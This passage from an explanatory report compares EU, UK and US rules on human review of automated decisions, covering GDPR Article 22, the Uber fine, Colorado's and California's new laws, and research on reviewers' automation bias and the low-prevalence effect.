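| A person before the decision | Closing a platform worker's account; acting on a face-recognition match | All decisions of that kind |
| A person on request | Challenging an automated loan refusal; complaining about a removed post | Those that someone challenges |
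| A person supervising the system | Running a high-risk AI system | Whichever ones the supervisor examines |

Reviewing decisions only on request takes less staff time than reviewing them all before they take effect, but it helps only people who know they can ask. Suppose a lender's software refuses 10,000 applicants, 400 of them wrongly. If a tenth of all refused applicants ask for a review and reviewers correct 70% of the errors they see, staff do 1,000 reviews and 28 people get their loans, while 372 errors remain. Having a person review every refusal before it takes effect would correct 280 errors but take 10,000 reviews.

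European and British laws rarely set an audit rate, and none of those described below has an equivalent of the American rule that laboratories must rescreen 10% of negative smears. In *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) asks organisations to document their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable error, but it does not specify a sample size.

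### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or "similarly significantly" affects them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour by automated processing alone.

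Under the 2017 guidelines from European data protection authorities, a decision can be "solely" automated for the purposes of Article 22 even if a person takes part in it. The guidelines say that a "token review" is not enough to take a decision outside the article. If a clerk approves every score without considering it, the decision is still solely automated.

A legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual status, as when an agency refuses a social benefit. The term "similarly significant" is vaguer. The GDPR's examples are online recruitment without human involvement and the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Most targeted advertising does not meet this standard.

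The authorities also read Article 22 as a ban, so an organisation has to comply even if nobody objects. An organisation may still make a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

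The human intervention must also be real. An older ICO post quotes European guidance that the reviewer needs "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". A call-centre worker who can only read out the system's answer would not qualify.

Article 22 is stricter about sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. Even when a solely automated decision is necessary for a contract, an organisation can base it on such data only with the person's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest. In either case, the organisation must protect the person's rights.

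A confidence threshold doesn't satisfy Article 22 by itself. If a lender sends uncertain applications to staff and lets software refuse the rest, those refusals are still solely automated, and the lender needs an exception for them. Auditing a random 5% of these refusals afterwards would help the lender find mistakes, but the other 95% would still have no human involvement.

### When a credit score is the decision

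Many organisations buy scores from another company and make the final decision themselves. The EU's Court of Justice considered this arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau whose scores predict whether people will repay. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving that person's SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

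On 7 December 2023, the Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, applicants could have gone unprotected, because the lender might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duties under Article 22.

The same reasoning could apply to companies that sell fraud scores or hiring tests. However, "draws strongly" has no numerical threshold. A bank probably draws strongly on scores if it refuses 98% of applicants with low ones, but probably doesn't if it approves half of them. A company that sells scores may not know how much a bank relies on them unless it asks.

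People can challenge a score more easily if they know how it was produced. In a second case, decided in February 2025, the Court ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must take that claim to the relevant authority or court rather than refuse to answer. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling three months later, giving a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

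### The Digital Omnibus and Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new text would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which they are lawful. It would also have let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

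The part of the Digital Omnibus that became law in July 2026 amends the AI Act, not the GDPR. In mid-October, Rijo still described the GDPR's original Article 22, with its three exceptions, as current law and the Commission's change as an attempt, so the package had not changed Article 22 by then.

### The €825 million fine on Uber

The largest penalty under Article 22 so far is a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), imposed it in a decision dated 17 August 2026, which became public four days later. The case began with complaints from 171 French Uber drivers, which a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, took to the French data protection authority, CNIL, in 2020. The AP led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

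The case covers events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software monitored drivers' behavior and passenger ratings. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the software temporarily suspended some drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. Low ratings could also lead to temporary deactivation, and the AP found that the software permanently deactivated some drivers whose ratings stayed low.

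#### The regulator's reasoning

The AP considered the effect significant because a deactivated driver can't earn money through Uber. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that these were automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention". The GDPR allows a company to score and remove drivers, but Uber broke the law by letting software remove them by itself. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a statement by Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair: "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

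The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. A driver who doesn't know that software made a decision has little reason to ask for human review.

The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Uber's 2025 turnover was about €44.5 billion, so the maximum was about €1.78 billion. The fine was a little under half of that.

#### Uber's defence and appeal

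Uber calls the decision wrong and the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never permanently deactivated drivers for suspected fraud without human review. It also denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations for low ratings, which contradicts the AP's finding. It says its policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension.

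Uber also argues that few drivers were affected, since it deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation, and it excludes the fraud suspensions. The AP has not published a total, so outsiders can't tell how many drivers lost income.

Whether a brief suspension counts as significant is debatable. A driver suspended for two days could lose a weekend's income, and one living from week to week could miss a rent payment. An immediate suspension might still be justified when a passenger reports an assault. It is harder to justify for a suspected detour, because Uber can refund the passenger later if a person confirms the fraud.

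The European Data Protection Board reported on 8 October, in its summary *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, that Uber had stopped the violations and appealed. No court had given a final judgment. The founder of PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, told Reuters that the group was preparing a class action for compensation.

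IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) predicts that the appeal will help define the difference between software that flags a case for a person and software whose recommendation is in effect the decision. The appeal may not do so, because the AP found that nobody was involved and therefore did not need to decide how careful a human review has to be. The courts would face that question only if Uber showed that staff had taken part in the deactivations.

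### British law since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its version now treats automated decisions quite differently from the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

| | EU | UK |
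|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions using ordinary data | Banned unless an exception applies | Allowed with safeguards |
| Automated decisions using sensitive data | Explicit consent or substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or substantial public interest plus a contract or legal basis |
| Human review on request | Required under the contract and consent exceptions | Required as a safeguard |

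Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Article 22B restricts significant decisions based "entirely or partly" on sensitive data, so one health field among 50 ordinary ones can trigger the stricter rule. Article 22C contains the safeguards, which Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* lists as telling people about the decision, letting them make representations, giving them human intervention and letting them contest the result.

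Article 22D allows a minister to specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement. While Parliament was considering the bill, Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* warned that a government could use this power to waive restrictions where a person can't influence the technology in practice. A minister could also use it to specify that rubber-stamping doesn't count.

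Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the regulator describing the reform as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". According to Chambers and Partners' *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, employers can use automated decisions significantly more easily in the UK than in the EU. According to Computer Weekly, Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that the government's approach and the Act had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making".

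#### The regulator's test

The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026), the final version was due that summer, and a statutory code is not expected to take effect until 2027. But the ICO still called the guidance "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November. Organisations have therefore had to apply the new law for most of its first year with only draft guidance.

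The ICO explains its test most fully in *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment. The test is whether a person can really influence the decision before it is applied, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The people who designed the scoring system don't meet it, because they did their work long before any candidate applied.

In a case study from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), a hiring tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager can see every candidate's answers and is trained to review all the scores. In practice, the manager concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of the reds as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button to reject them.

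The same hiring process can therefore include both human and automated decisions, because the manager reads the successful candidate's file carefully but may barely look at a rejected candidate's. Counting the files the manager opened would not reveal this if most belonged to green candidates. An employer would have to check, for each colour, how long the manager spent on the files and how often the manager departed from the tool's rating.

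The ICO found that most of the employers it spoke to believed their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence suggested that some decisions were in practice solely automated. It also cited a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. Employers can now either involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate, or accept that some decisions are automated and provide the Article 22C safeguards.

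#### Criticism from Parliament

On 14 September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for clearer safeguards in the UK GDPR and a new AI law under which people would be told when AI is used in significant decisions about them. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) says that the "mere presence" of a person is not enough for meaningful involvement.

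Article 22A already contains the requirement for meaningful involvement, so repeating it in another law would add little. Other proposals would change more. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee wants a regulator to approve systems that pose a high risk to human rights before anyone deploys them. That regulator could ask for evidence that reviewers catch errors, which someone challenging a single decision is unlikely to have.

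The government had two months to reply. Privacy International says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed with no commitments.

### Supervising high-risk AI systems

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as products and applies alongside the GDPR's rules on decisions about people. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, access to public benefits and some medical devices.

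Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely. They should remain aware of automation bias, which the Act specifically mentions. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support.

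Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. One overseer could watch a dashboard while a hiring system rejects thousands of candidates, and step in only if something looks wrong. The system might comply with Article 14 while its rejections breach Article 22 of the GDPR, because nobody considered the candidates individually.

#### Two people for a biometric match

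The AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as comparing a face on a street camera with a list of wanted people. An organisation can't act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule also doesn't cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

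If each reviewer catches 70% of false matches, one reviewer lets through 30%. Two would let through only 9% if their mistakes were independent. But a stranger who closely resembles the wanted person may fool both, and then the second check adds much less. Hiding the first reviewer's answer keeps the second from copying it, but doesn't make the faces easier to tell apart.

#### The postponed dates

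The high-risk rules do not yet apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main general protection in the EU for people facing automated decisions.

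In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says how to carry out or enforce the oversight requirement, or exactly who the overseer should be. The Act does specify the overseer's abilities and powers, but not how many systems one person may oversee, how many outputs they must check or what share of errors they must catch.

### Content moderation and platform work

The EU's Digital Services Act lets a platform remove a post automatically, but the platform can't leave the user's complaint entirely to software. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain about a removal or a suspended account, and qualified staff must supervise how the platform handles complaints. Small companies are generally exempt. The Act also requires platforms to publish indicators of their moderation software's accuracy and possible error rate. It sets no sample size, but a platform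 would need something like a random audit to produce a reliable figure.

The Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, including drivers and couriers. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Under Article 10, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the directive makes no exception for consent or a contract, so it is stricter on the kind of decision in the Uber case.

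Workers can also ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. It must have enough competent staff to oversee its software and may not punish them for overriding it. At least every two years, it must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, and it must involve their representatives. This requirement does not set an audit rate.

### Protection or nominal sign-off

The best argument for these laws is that they let people challenge a decision without first proving it wrong. The French drivers would have struggled to show that Uber's fraud scores were mistaken, because Uber held the evidence. Under Article 22, the AP only had to establish that Uber had made a significant decision without human involvement. A human reviewer can also consider things the software never recorded, such as a closed road that explains a detour.

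The guidelines on token reviews, the SCHUFA judgment and the ICO's hiring example are all concerned with how a decision was really made, so an organisation can't avoid the rules just by hiring someone to click "approve" or by buying its scores elsewhere.

Even so, the laws give organisations a reason to exaggerate human involvement. An organisation that can show meaningful involvement avoids the ban in the EU and the Article 22C safeguards in the UK. A manager who has two hours for 500 applications can spend about 14 seconds on each. The employer may believe that a person is deciding, and a rejected candidate cannot see how long the manager spent.

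The British approach may make employers less tempted to pretend that a person made the decision, because they can openly automate rejections and offer a proper review to anyone who asks. That review might help a candidate more than a 14-second glance, since the reviewer could spend time on one file and read the candidate's own explanation. But this works only if rejected candidates learn that software made the decision, and many may still be too discouraged to ask.

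Reviewers can also pass the work back to a machine. McClune cites a report that OpenAI dismissed several contractors for using AI to grade its models' answers, which they had been hired to grade themselves. A rule that requires a person's approval would not reveal this, because the approval would look the same either way.

Records of overrides can help show whether human review is nominal. In its toolkit, the ICO asks organisations to log overrides with reasons and to give reviewers a manageable caseload. Suppose a manager signs 5,000 automated refusals and changes none. The system may be excellent, or the manager may not be reading the files. If a blind audit of 300 of those refusals finds six errors, there are probably about 100 among the 5,000. A manager who caught even half of them would have changed about 50 decisions, so the lack of overrides would be strong evidence that the review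 was nominal.

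## American law on human involvement

The United States has no general right to a human decision comparable to Article 22 of the GDPR. Whether a person must look at a case depends on the state, the industry and the kind of decision. A federal rule requires laboratories to rescreen a tenth of their negative cervical smears, but no federal law requires employers to have a person read an application before rejecting it. Constitutional due process can entitle people to a hearing before the government cuts off a benefit, but it doesn't bind private companies.

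States have been filling the gap in different ways. *AI Rules Are Moving Fast*, an overview by the law firm Parsons Behle & Latimer, lists Colorado, California, Illinois, Texas and New York City as places with new or changing rules on automated hiring tools. Some laws require only disclosure. Since October 2026, Connecticut employers have had to state in layoff notices whether AI was involved, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026). Colorado and California also require a person to review some decisions.

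### Colorado's presumption about scores

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect. It covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services that an automated system "materially influences". If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain it and the system's role in it. The person can then ask for a human review, which the organisation must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

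A system materially influences a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. A rejected applicant can hardly prove this, because only the recruiter could know how much a score mattered. The attorney general's rules, adopted on 19 November 2026, therefore put the burden of proof on the employer. Under the adopted text, quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the state presumes that a score, rank or recommendation influenced the decision if the employer looked at it before or while deciding.

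To rebut the presumption, an employer needs evidence about the person who made the decision. The employer can show that this person independently reviewed substantial information other than the score, and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Evidence that the employer decided against the system's output also helps.

In a hiring example from the rules, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

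All of this evidence concerns how the manager worked, which is sensible because even a conscientious manager may not know whether a score swayed them. This focus also means that a company whose manager spent 14 seconds on each application would struggle to show that the time was enough.

A successful rebuttal means the law does not cover the decision, so the applicant gets neither the explanation nor the review. The presumption has no bearing on whether the employer discriminated.

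#### The review itself

Under the statute's definition of meaningful human review, the reviewer must have training and the authority to approve, change or override the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs to know what the system is for, where it is unreliable, what kinds of data it uses and which factors mainly produced the result. Under the adopted rules, an employer has 10 days to confirm a request and 45 days to complete the review, and AI "may not assist".

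Enforcement is much weaker. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, which gives applicants no new right to sue. Until 2030, an organisation generally gets 60 days to correct a fixable violation, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

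Nobody is enforcing the law for now. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the earlier Colorado law in April 2026. Staney reports that a court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. In early December, the rules were adopted but not yet final.

### California's rules on discipline and dismissal

California's Senate Bill 947, signed on 30 September 2026, protects people who already have a job. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) explains that from 1 July 2027, employers may not discipline or dismiss someone based solely on an automated system's output. If they rely primarily on that output, a human reviewer must first corroborate it with other information, such as a manager's evaluation, the person's work or interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.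 If the employer goes ahead, the worker receives a written notice and can ask for a description of the data the system used.

A reviewer who must corroborate an automated decision has to do more than sign it, but corroboration works only if the other information is independent of the system. In 2018, a lawyer for Amazon described software that tracked each warehouse worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon said that supervisors could override the software. If a reviewer checked a low score from such a system against a personnel file full of the same system's warnings, the file would support the score even if the worker's scanner had been faulty. Talking to the worker's supervisor would be a better check.

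An employer may also claim that the score was only one factor among several, in which case neither the ban nor the corroboration duty applies. Colorado's presumption addresses such claims.

California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce SB 947, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. Workers can't sue under it. Amazon dismissed roughly 300 workers for inefficiency at one Baltimore warehouse in a little over a year. If SB 947 had applied there and each dismissal had been one violation, the maximum penalty would have been $150,000.

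### A rejected job applicant

Suppose software ranks 400 applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 40 résumés. An applicant ranked 212th receives an automatic rejection on 1 March.

In Colorado, the recruiter's use of the ranking triggers the presumption, and the employer can't rebut it because nobody opened the applicant's file. The employer must give her an explanation by 31 March. If she asks for a review, a trained person who can reverse the rejection must read her résumé without help from AI. If she asks on 31 March, the employer has until 15 May to finish the review. By then, the employer will probably have hired someone else, and the statute doesn't require it to keep the job open.

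In California, SB 947 doesn't help her, because the employer has neither disciplined nor dismissed her. The state privacy agency's rules on automated decisions might help her. They also start to apply on 1 January 2027. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, the rules cover businesses above certain size thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, when software makes a significant decision without human involvement.

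Under the rules, human involvement requires someone to understand what the system's output means, weigh it with any other relevant information, and be free to decide differently as a result. Nobody did this for the applicant, so the rules apply, and the employer must normally let her opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it.

However, an employer owes her neither if the tool only assesses her ability to do the job, works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Many hiring tools are meant to assess ability, so she may never get a human review. She would still have a right to notice beforehand and to information about how the tool used her data.

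The two states also differ when a recruiter does look at the file:

| What the recruiter did | Colorado's law | California's privacy rules |
|---|---|---|
| Never opened the file | Applies | Apply |
| Saw the score and glanced at the résumé | Applies unless the employer can show a real review | Probably apply |
| Saw the score, read the résumé and held an interview | Applies unless the employer rebuts the presumption, which it probably can | Don't apply if the recruiter understood the score and could depart from it |

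### A denied request for treatment

Now suppose a patient's doctor asks her health insurer to approve an operation, and the insurer's software concludes that it isn't medically necessary.

Colorado's law covers decisions about insurance claims but exempts most health insurers. It treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to the state's separate law on unfair discrimination by algorithms. It also exempts health plans, as "covered entities" under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, except in decisions about employment. Patients with exempt insurers would have to rely on the appeal rights in insurance law.

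Since January 2025, California's Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has barred insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, can decide whether care is medically necessary. This clinician must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The ban doesn't mention approvals, so it resembles the Canadian rule that lets software approve visa applicants but not refuse them.

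California insurers generally have five business days to decide an ordinary request once they have the information they need, and 72 hours for an urgent one. If the clinician denies the request, the patient can file a grievance with the insurer and then ask the state for an independent medical review. Outside clinicians conduct that review, and the insurer has to follow their decision. But the law sets no minimum time for the first clinician's review, and insurers' doctors can decide very quickly.

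Many Americans lack this protection because their employer funds their health plan itself and hires an insurer only to handle the claims. State insurance law generally can't regulate these plans. Federal rules don't require a clinician to make the first denial, but they let the patient appeal to someone who neither made that decision nor works under the person who did. If the dispute turns on medical judgement, the reviewer must consult a suitably trained health professional.

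### Federal agencies' own AI

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. Its memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, classes a use as high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, binding or otherwise significant effects. These may be effects on people's rights, safety or access to things such as jobs, housing, credit and government services. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including many in medicine and public benefits, but an agency's chief AI officer can conclude in writing that a particular use isn't.

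A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision. Adding a reviewer therefore doesn't exempt an agency from the requirements, although it can exempt a Californian employer from the privacy rules.

Agencies must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the people who run it. They must also provide suitable human oversight and a way to intervene. People harmed by a decision should, where appropriate, be able to get a timely human review and to appeal. The applicant ranked 212th could ask for such a review if she had applied to a federal agency, but the memorandum sets no deadline like Colorado's 45 days.

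Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Agencies must report waivers to OMB and publish a summary of them.

The official who decides which systems are high-impact and grants waivers also has the job of promoting AI in the agency. Similarly, Canadian departments score their own systems. A short list of waivers is therefore weak evidence of compliance, since an agency may have met every requirement or may have classed few of its systems as high-impact.

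### Objections about cost and delay

Businesses have objected most to Colorado's timetable. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other groups raised the issue at a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general adopted the rules six weeks before they were due to take effect. His department replied that he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this is not a binding promise.

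Crenshaw also complains that the department has published no estimate of the cost, which depends mainly on how many people ask for a review. Nobody yet knows that number. If an employer rejects 10,000 applicants a year and each review takes half an hour, the reviews will take 100 hours a year if 2% of those applicants ask for one and 1,000 hours if 20% do.

Several objections concern how many decisions the law covers. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, notes that Colorado's threshold is much lower than California's. Lenders feared that nearly every model output would count as influencing a credit decision, even when other factors determined the outcome. Their association, AFSA (2026), asked for a definition that excludes an output if independent factors played a much larger role. The department included that definition in its October draft.

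The Chamber's objection to the presumption is harder to answer. The October draft applied the presumption when the system's output matched the final decision, and Crenshaw argued that this penalises accuracy, because a careful reviewer will usually agree with a good tool. In the adopted wording that Staney quotes, the presumption depends instead on whether the employer saw the output. Careful reviewers still fall under it, but they can rebut it, which mainly requires keeping notes.

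The statute requires a trained reviewer who has the authority to override the system's output, considers the primary evidence, and does not default to that output. Crenshaw is less convincing in writing that it requires only the training and the authority.

People also disagree about what applicants should be told. The August draft of Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gave the example of a tenant charged a higher deposit because of a risk score of 82 out of 100. The landlord would have had to disclose the score and the data behind it. Crenshaw warns that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates and then commit fraud. A graduate student's comment on the rules, Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, argues for disclosure because people can't challenge a decision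 without knowing its grounds. For instance, a tenant who knows that the score reflects damage at an earlier address can send proof that someone else caused it. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

USFN's *Colorado Recalibrates AI Compliance Rules*, written for mortgage servicers, warns that human intervention can slow the whole process. Delay is less of a problem when the review comes after the decision, as in Colorado. For example, an employer can fill a vacancy while it reconsiders a rejected applicant, so most of the delay falls on the applicant.

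SB 947 can delay a dismissal, because the corroboration has to come first. SmarterArticles quotes Danielle Ochs, a lawyer for employers, who objects to "having 10 hoops you have to jump through per tool". The legislature had already dropped the requirement that employers tell workers about these systems in advance, after the governor vetoed an earlier bill in 2025, complaining that its notification requirements were unfocused. Supporters reply that the burden on workers is greater. Annette Bernhardt, a labour researcher at Berkeley, described being monitored and controlled by an algorithm as dehumanising.

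Human review requires health insurers to pay for clinicians' time. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 requests a year and its software recommends refusing 8,000. At ten minutes each, clinicians would need about 1,330 hours to review the proposed refusals, compared with nearly 16,700 hours to review every request. Patients whose requests the software approves don't have to wait for a clinician. An insurer that considered only its own costs might not pay for even the 1,330 hours, because a wrongful refusal saves it the price of the treatment unless the patient appeals.

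## How well reviewers catch errors

A trigger only determines which decisions a person reviews. If reviewers catch 70% of the errors sent to them, as earlier examples assumed, they miss 30% even when the trigger sends them every error. The catch rate also varies between triggers, because people who rarely find errors tend to miss more of them. In the worked example, one in five of the low-scoring decisions was wrong, so reviewers found errors often. Only 1% of the confident decisions were wrong, so someone auditing those at random would read 100 files, on average, for each error.

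### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues measured it in 2005 with simulated baggage X-rays. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

The effect also appears among experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 breast radiologists over nine months, so that about 1% of all the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found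 seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in daily practice, so those seven were plainly visible. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways too, but the radiologists had more reason to try hard in the clinic, where they thought the patients were real.

Rarity seems to affect people's willingness to report a target more than their ability to detect one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much stronger evidence before reporting one. This shift was about 1.8 standard deviations, though the true shift may be smaller because the largest shifts came from small studies. People's ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. Professionals showed no reliable difference from novices.

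Telling people after each case whether they were right made the shift larger, probably because the feedback was nearly always "correct, nothing there". Reviewers in a random audit seldom get this feedback, so the shift may be smaller for them than for people in some of the experiments. But the experiments used pictures and letters rather than visa files or insurance claims, so the size of the shift in document audits has to be measured there.

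### Automation bias

Reviewers also miss errors because they have seen the system's answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of findings and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

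| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the best group still got more than half of these cases wrong. The experiment had no unaided readings for comparison, so it can't show how much of the gap came from bad suggestions lowering accuracy and how much from good ones raising it. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the experiment measured reactions to a simulated system, not to one in clinical use.

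In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the British screening programme assess 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when they used it, and eye-tracking showed that they looked at these images less. But on 14 healthy women whom the tool wrongly flagged, the readers improved, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%. The study was small, and nearly half of its cases were AI errors. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that the researchers want others to interpret the results with care and use them to design further studies.

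An audit of confident approvals contains only cases where the system found nothing wrong, so this result is a strong reason to hide the system's answer from the auditor.

Other studies are more encouraging. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane cites a study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of specialists, published in the same journal a week after the eye-tracking study. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which doctors' notes were nearly indistinguishable whether or not a chatbot had assisted the consultation. The doctors apparently did not just copy the chatbot, but the trial does not show how many of its mistakes they would catch.

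*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Participants were far more likely to make correct decisions when the AI's advice was correct, but when it was wrong, they were less accurate than people working alone. An AI tool can improve a doctor's results overall while making the doctor worse at catching the tool's errors.

### Whether oversight reduces discrimination

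In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or loan 12 times, and was paid according to how well one of the chosen applicants had performed in an earlier task. A third decided alone, a third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men.

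The professionals followed the generic AI and the fair AI equally often, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate, and they could see how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. Their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because people could override its advice to suit their own preferences. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

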